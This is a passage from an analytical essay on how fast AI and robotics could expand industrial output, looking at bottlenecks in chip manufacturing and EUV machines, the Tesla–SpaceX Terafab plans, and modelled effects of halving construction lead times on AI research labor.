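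All these estimates depend on AI and robots that can do nearly everything human workers do, and Binder says current systems aren't close to this. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse (2026) interviews Binder about his estimates. A forum user who shared the interview thinks Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely one is.

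### Obstacles in the chip supply chain

An average over 400 industries can hide one very slow supplier. A reader commenting on Binder's longer series, *The AI industrial explosion*, suggested that leading-edge chips would be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that companies could make up for long lead times by expanding production more. He added that one of his larger sectors might hide a bottleneck.

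EUV optics could be a bottleneck of this kind, because extra money can't quickly produce more people with the skill to make Zeiss's mirrors. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that much of the knowledge in chip technology passes from master to apprentice outside the AI labs, which leaves little data for training an AI. Robots could eventually learn the work through practice, but they would need access to the workshops and many expensive mirrors to practice on.

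Qualifying a new fab process, which means proving that it makes working chips reliably, is also slow because a leading-edge wafer takes about three months to become a finished processor. If engineers needed eight full production runs, each based on the results of the last, the runs alone would take two years, even if AI analyzed each result instantly. Engineers can save time by testing some steps separately and running several versions in parallel. AI could reduce the number of runs by choosing better experiments.

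Permits depend on local governments and residents. Binder argues that if one state or country refuses automated industry, another will accept it. That is plausible for new factories, but existing fabs, trained workers and power lines are hard to move.

The first robots would also compete with AI researchers for chips and money. Ten million robots at $30,000 each would cost $300 billion, about 40% of what the four largest technology companies plan to spend on capital projects in 2026. Binder's series assumes that 1 quadrillion operations a second is enough to match a human brain. An H100 does about twice that in 8-bit arithmetic, so ten million robots would need 5 million H100-equivalents, about 15% of the world's stock in mid-2026. Plausible estimates of the computation needed to match a brain span a factor of 10,000, so the robots could need very few chips or more than exist.

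Robots would be worth the chips they use if they were as capable as Binder assumes. A $30,000 robot that replaced $30-an-hour labor around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. Less capable robots would use up chips for years before they helped make more.

### Terafab

Terafab, the chip factory that Tesla and SpaceX plan in Grimes County, Texas, shows how fast a wealthy owner hopes to build with today's methods. Musk wants to make, package and test processors and memory at this one site. The chips would go into Tesla's Optimus robots and self-driving taxis, and SpaceX's orbital data centers.

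Terafab's first phase will cost $16.8 billion, about as much as one ordinary memory fab. According to NTN24's *¿Qué es Terafab?*, the plans allow for up to four phases costing $55–119 billion in total. The complete site would have 100 million square feet of floor space, which Hong (2026), in *Everything’s bigger in Texas*, calls five times the size of the world's largest building.

Reports differ on how far construction had got in late 2026. Origo's *Megkezdődött Elon Musk gigantikus chipgyárának építése, ez lehet a világ legnagyobb épülete* (2026) cites industry data according to which the first phase started in October. Photographs in *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab обретает формы* (2026) show buildings going up by the end of November. But KXXV's *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County* reports that the construction window opened only on December 1 and runs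 to the end of 2028, and that county officials were still reviewing permits. Peddie's *Tesla, SpaceX bet big on Terafab* reports that nearly 900 residents have signed a petition about the project.

Musk aims to reach volume production by the third quarter of 2028, though he told investors that he put "big error bars" on the date, as Deccan Chronicle's *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk* (2026) reports. A research fab in Austin should produce a first test chip in mid-2027.

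The manufacturing process may not be ready by 2028. Intel joined Terafab as its main manufacturing partner in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Intel joins Musk’s Terafab as foundry partner in $25B chip megaproject* (2026), and Tesla plans to use Intel's 14A process. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon’s Terafab Is Moving at “Light Speed”* (2026) says Intel expects risk production, the first small batches on a new process, in 2028 and high-volume production in 2029.

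Musk has since rejected the idea that TSMC might run the fab, though Origo reports that he hasn't ruled out leasing part of it to the company.

EUV machines are another obstacle. Jacobs (2026), in *Elon Musk outlines Tesla-SpaceX "Terafab" to build advanced chips in Austin*, quotes the Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon as saying that a new customer probably waits a couple of years for one. Musk has spoken of starting with 100,000 wafers a month. By Patel's figures, that is enough for about 22 gigawatts of Rubin chips a year if the memory came from elsewhere. Processing that many wafers would take about 41 EUV machines at Patel's cautious estimate of machine speed, nearly half of ASML's planned output for 2027.

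The long-term goal of a terawatt of computing a year is far beyond any current supply chain. With Rubin chips, it would take 55 million 3 nm wafers a year, about three times TSMC's recent shipments of wafers of all kinds. It would also take about 3,500 EUV machines, and the world is projected to have only around 755 at the end of 2030. Better chips and faster machines would lower both numbers, but not enough to make the goal realistic soon.

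### If lead times fell by half

If companies kept their present plans and only finished them sooner, shorter lead times would produce a one-time increase in annual additions. For example, if power additions grow 1.2x a year, finishing every project two years earlier would raise annual additions by 44%, after which growth would return to 1.2x a year.

The gain would continue if each round of expansion had to wait for the last one to finish. Two rounds would then fit into the time of one, so the annual growth factor for additions would be squared, from 1.2x to 1.44x.

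The table applies this second case to the middle of the power estimate, with hardware improving 1.33x a year and software fixed. It assumes lead times fall from four years to two for projects that start in 2028, so the first extra capacity arrives in 2030. Research labor is scaled so that its late 2026 level equals 1.

| End of year | Research labor, present lead times | Research labor, lead times halved |
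|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 2030 | 10 | 11 |
| 2032 | 26 | 37 |
| 2035 | 109 | 258 |

Research labor would grow about 1.9x a year from 2030 to 2035 instead of 1.6x. It would be only about 8% higher by the end of 2030, but 2.4 times as high by 2035.

The effect before 2030 is small because most of the fabs and turbines that will supply AI by then are already on order or under construction. Until then, AI can also grow by using wafers that would have gone to phones and the grid's spare capacity. Once those one-time gains run out, growth depends on how fast companies can add factories and machines. If EUV machines were the limit after 2030, for example, halving the time each expansion takes would raise the fleet's growth from 16% to 35% a year. With hardware improving 1.28x a year, research labor would grow 1.7x a year instead of 1.5x, and a tenfold increase would take about four years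 instead of six.

Faster building would also require money sooner. If power additions grew 1.44x a year, capital spending would need to grow at about the same rate, near the top of the 1.3x to 1.5x range that investors seem likely to fund.
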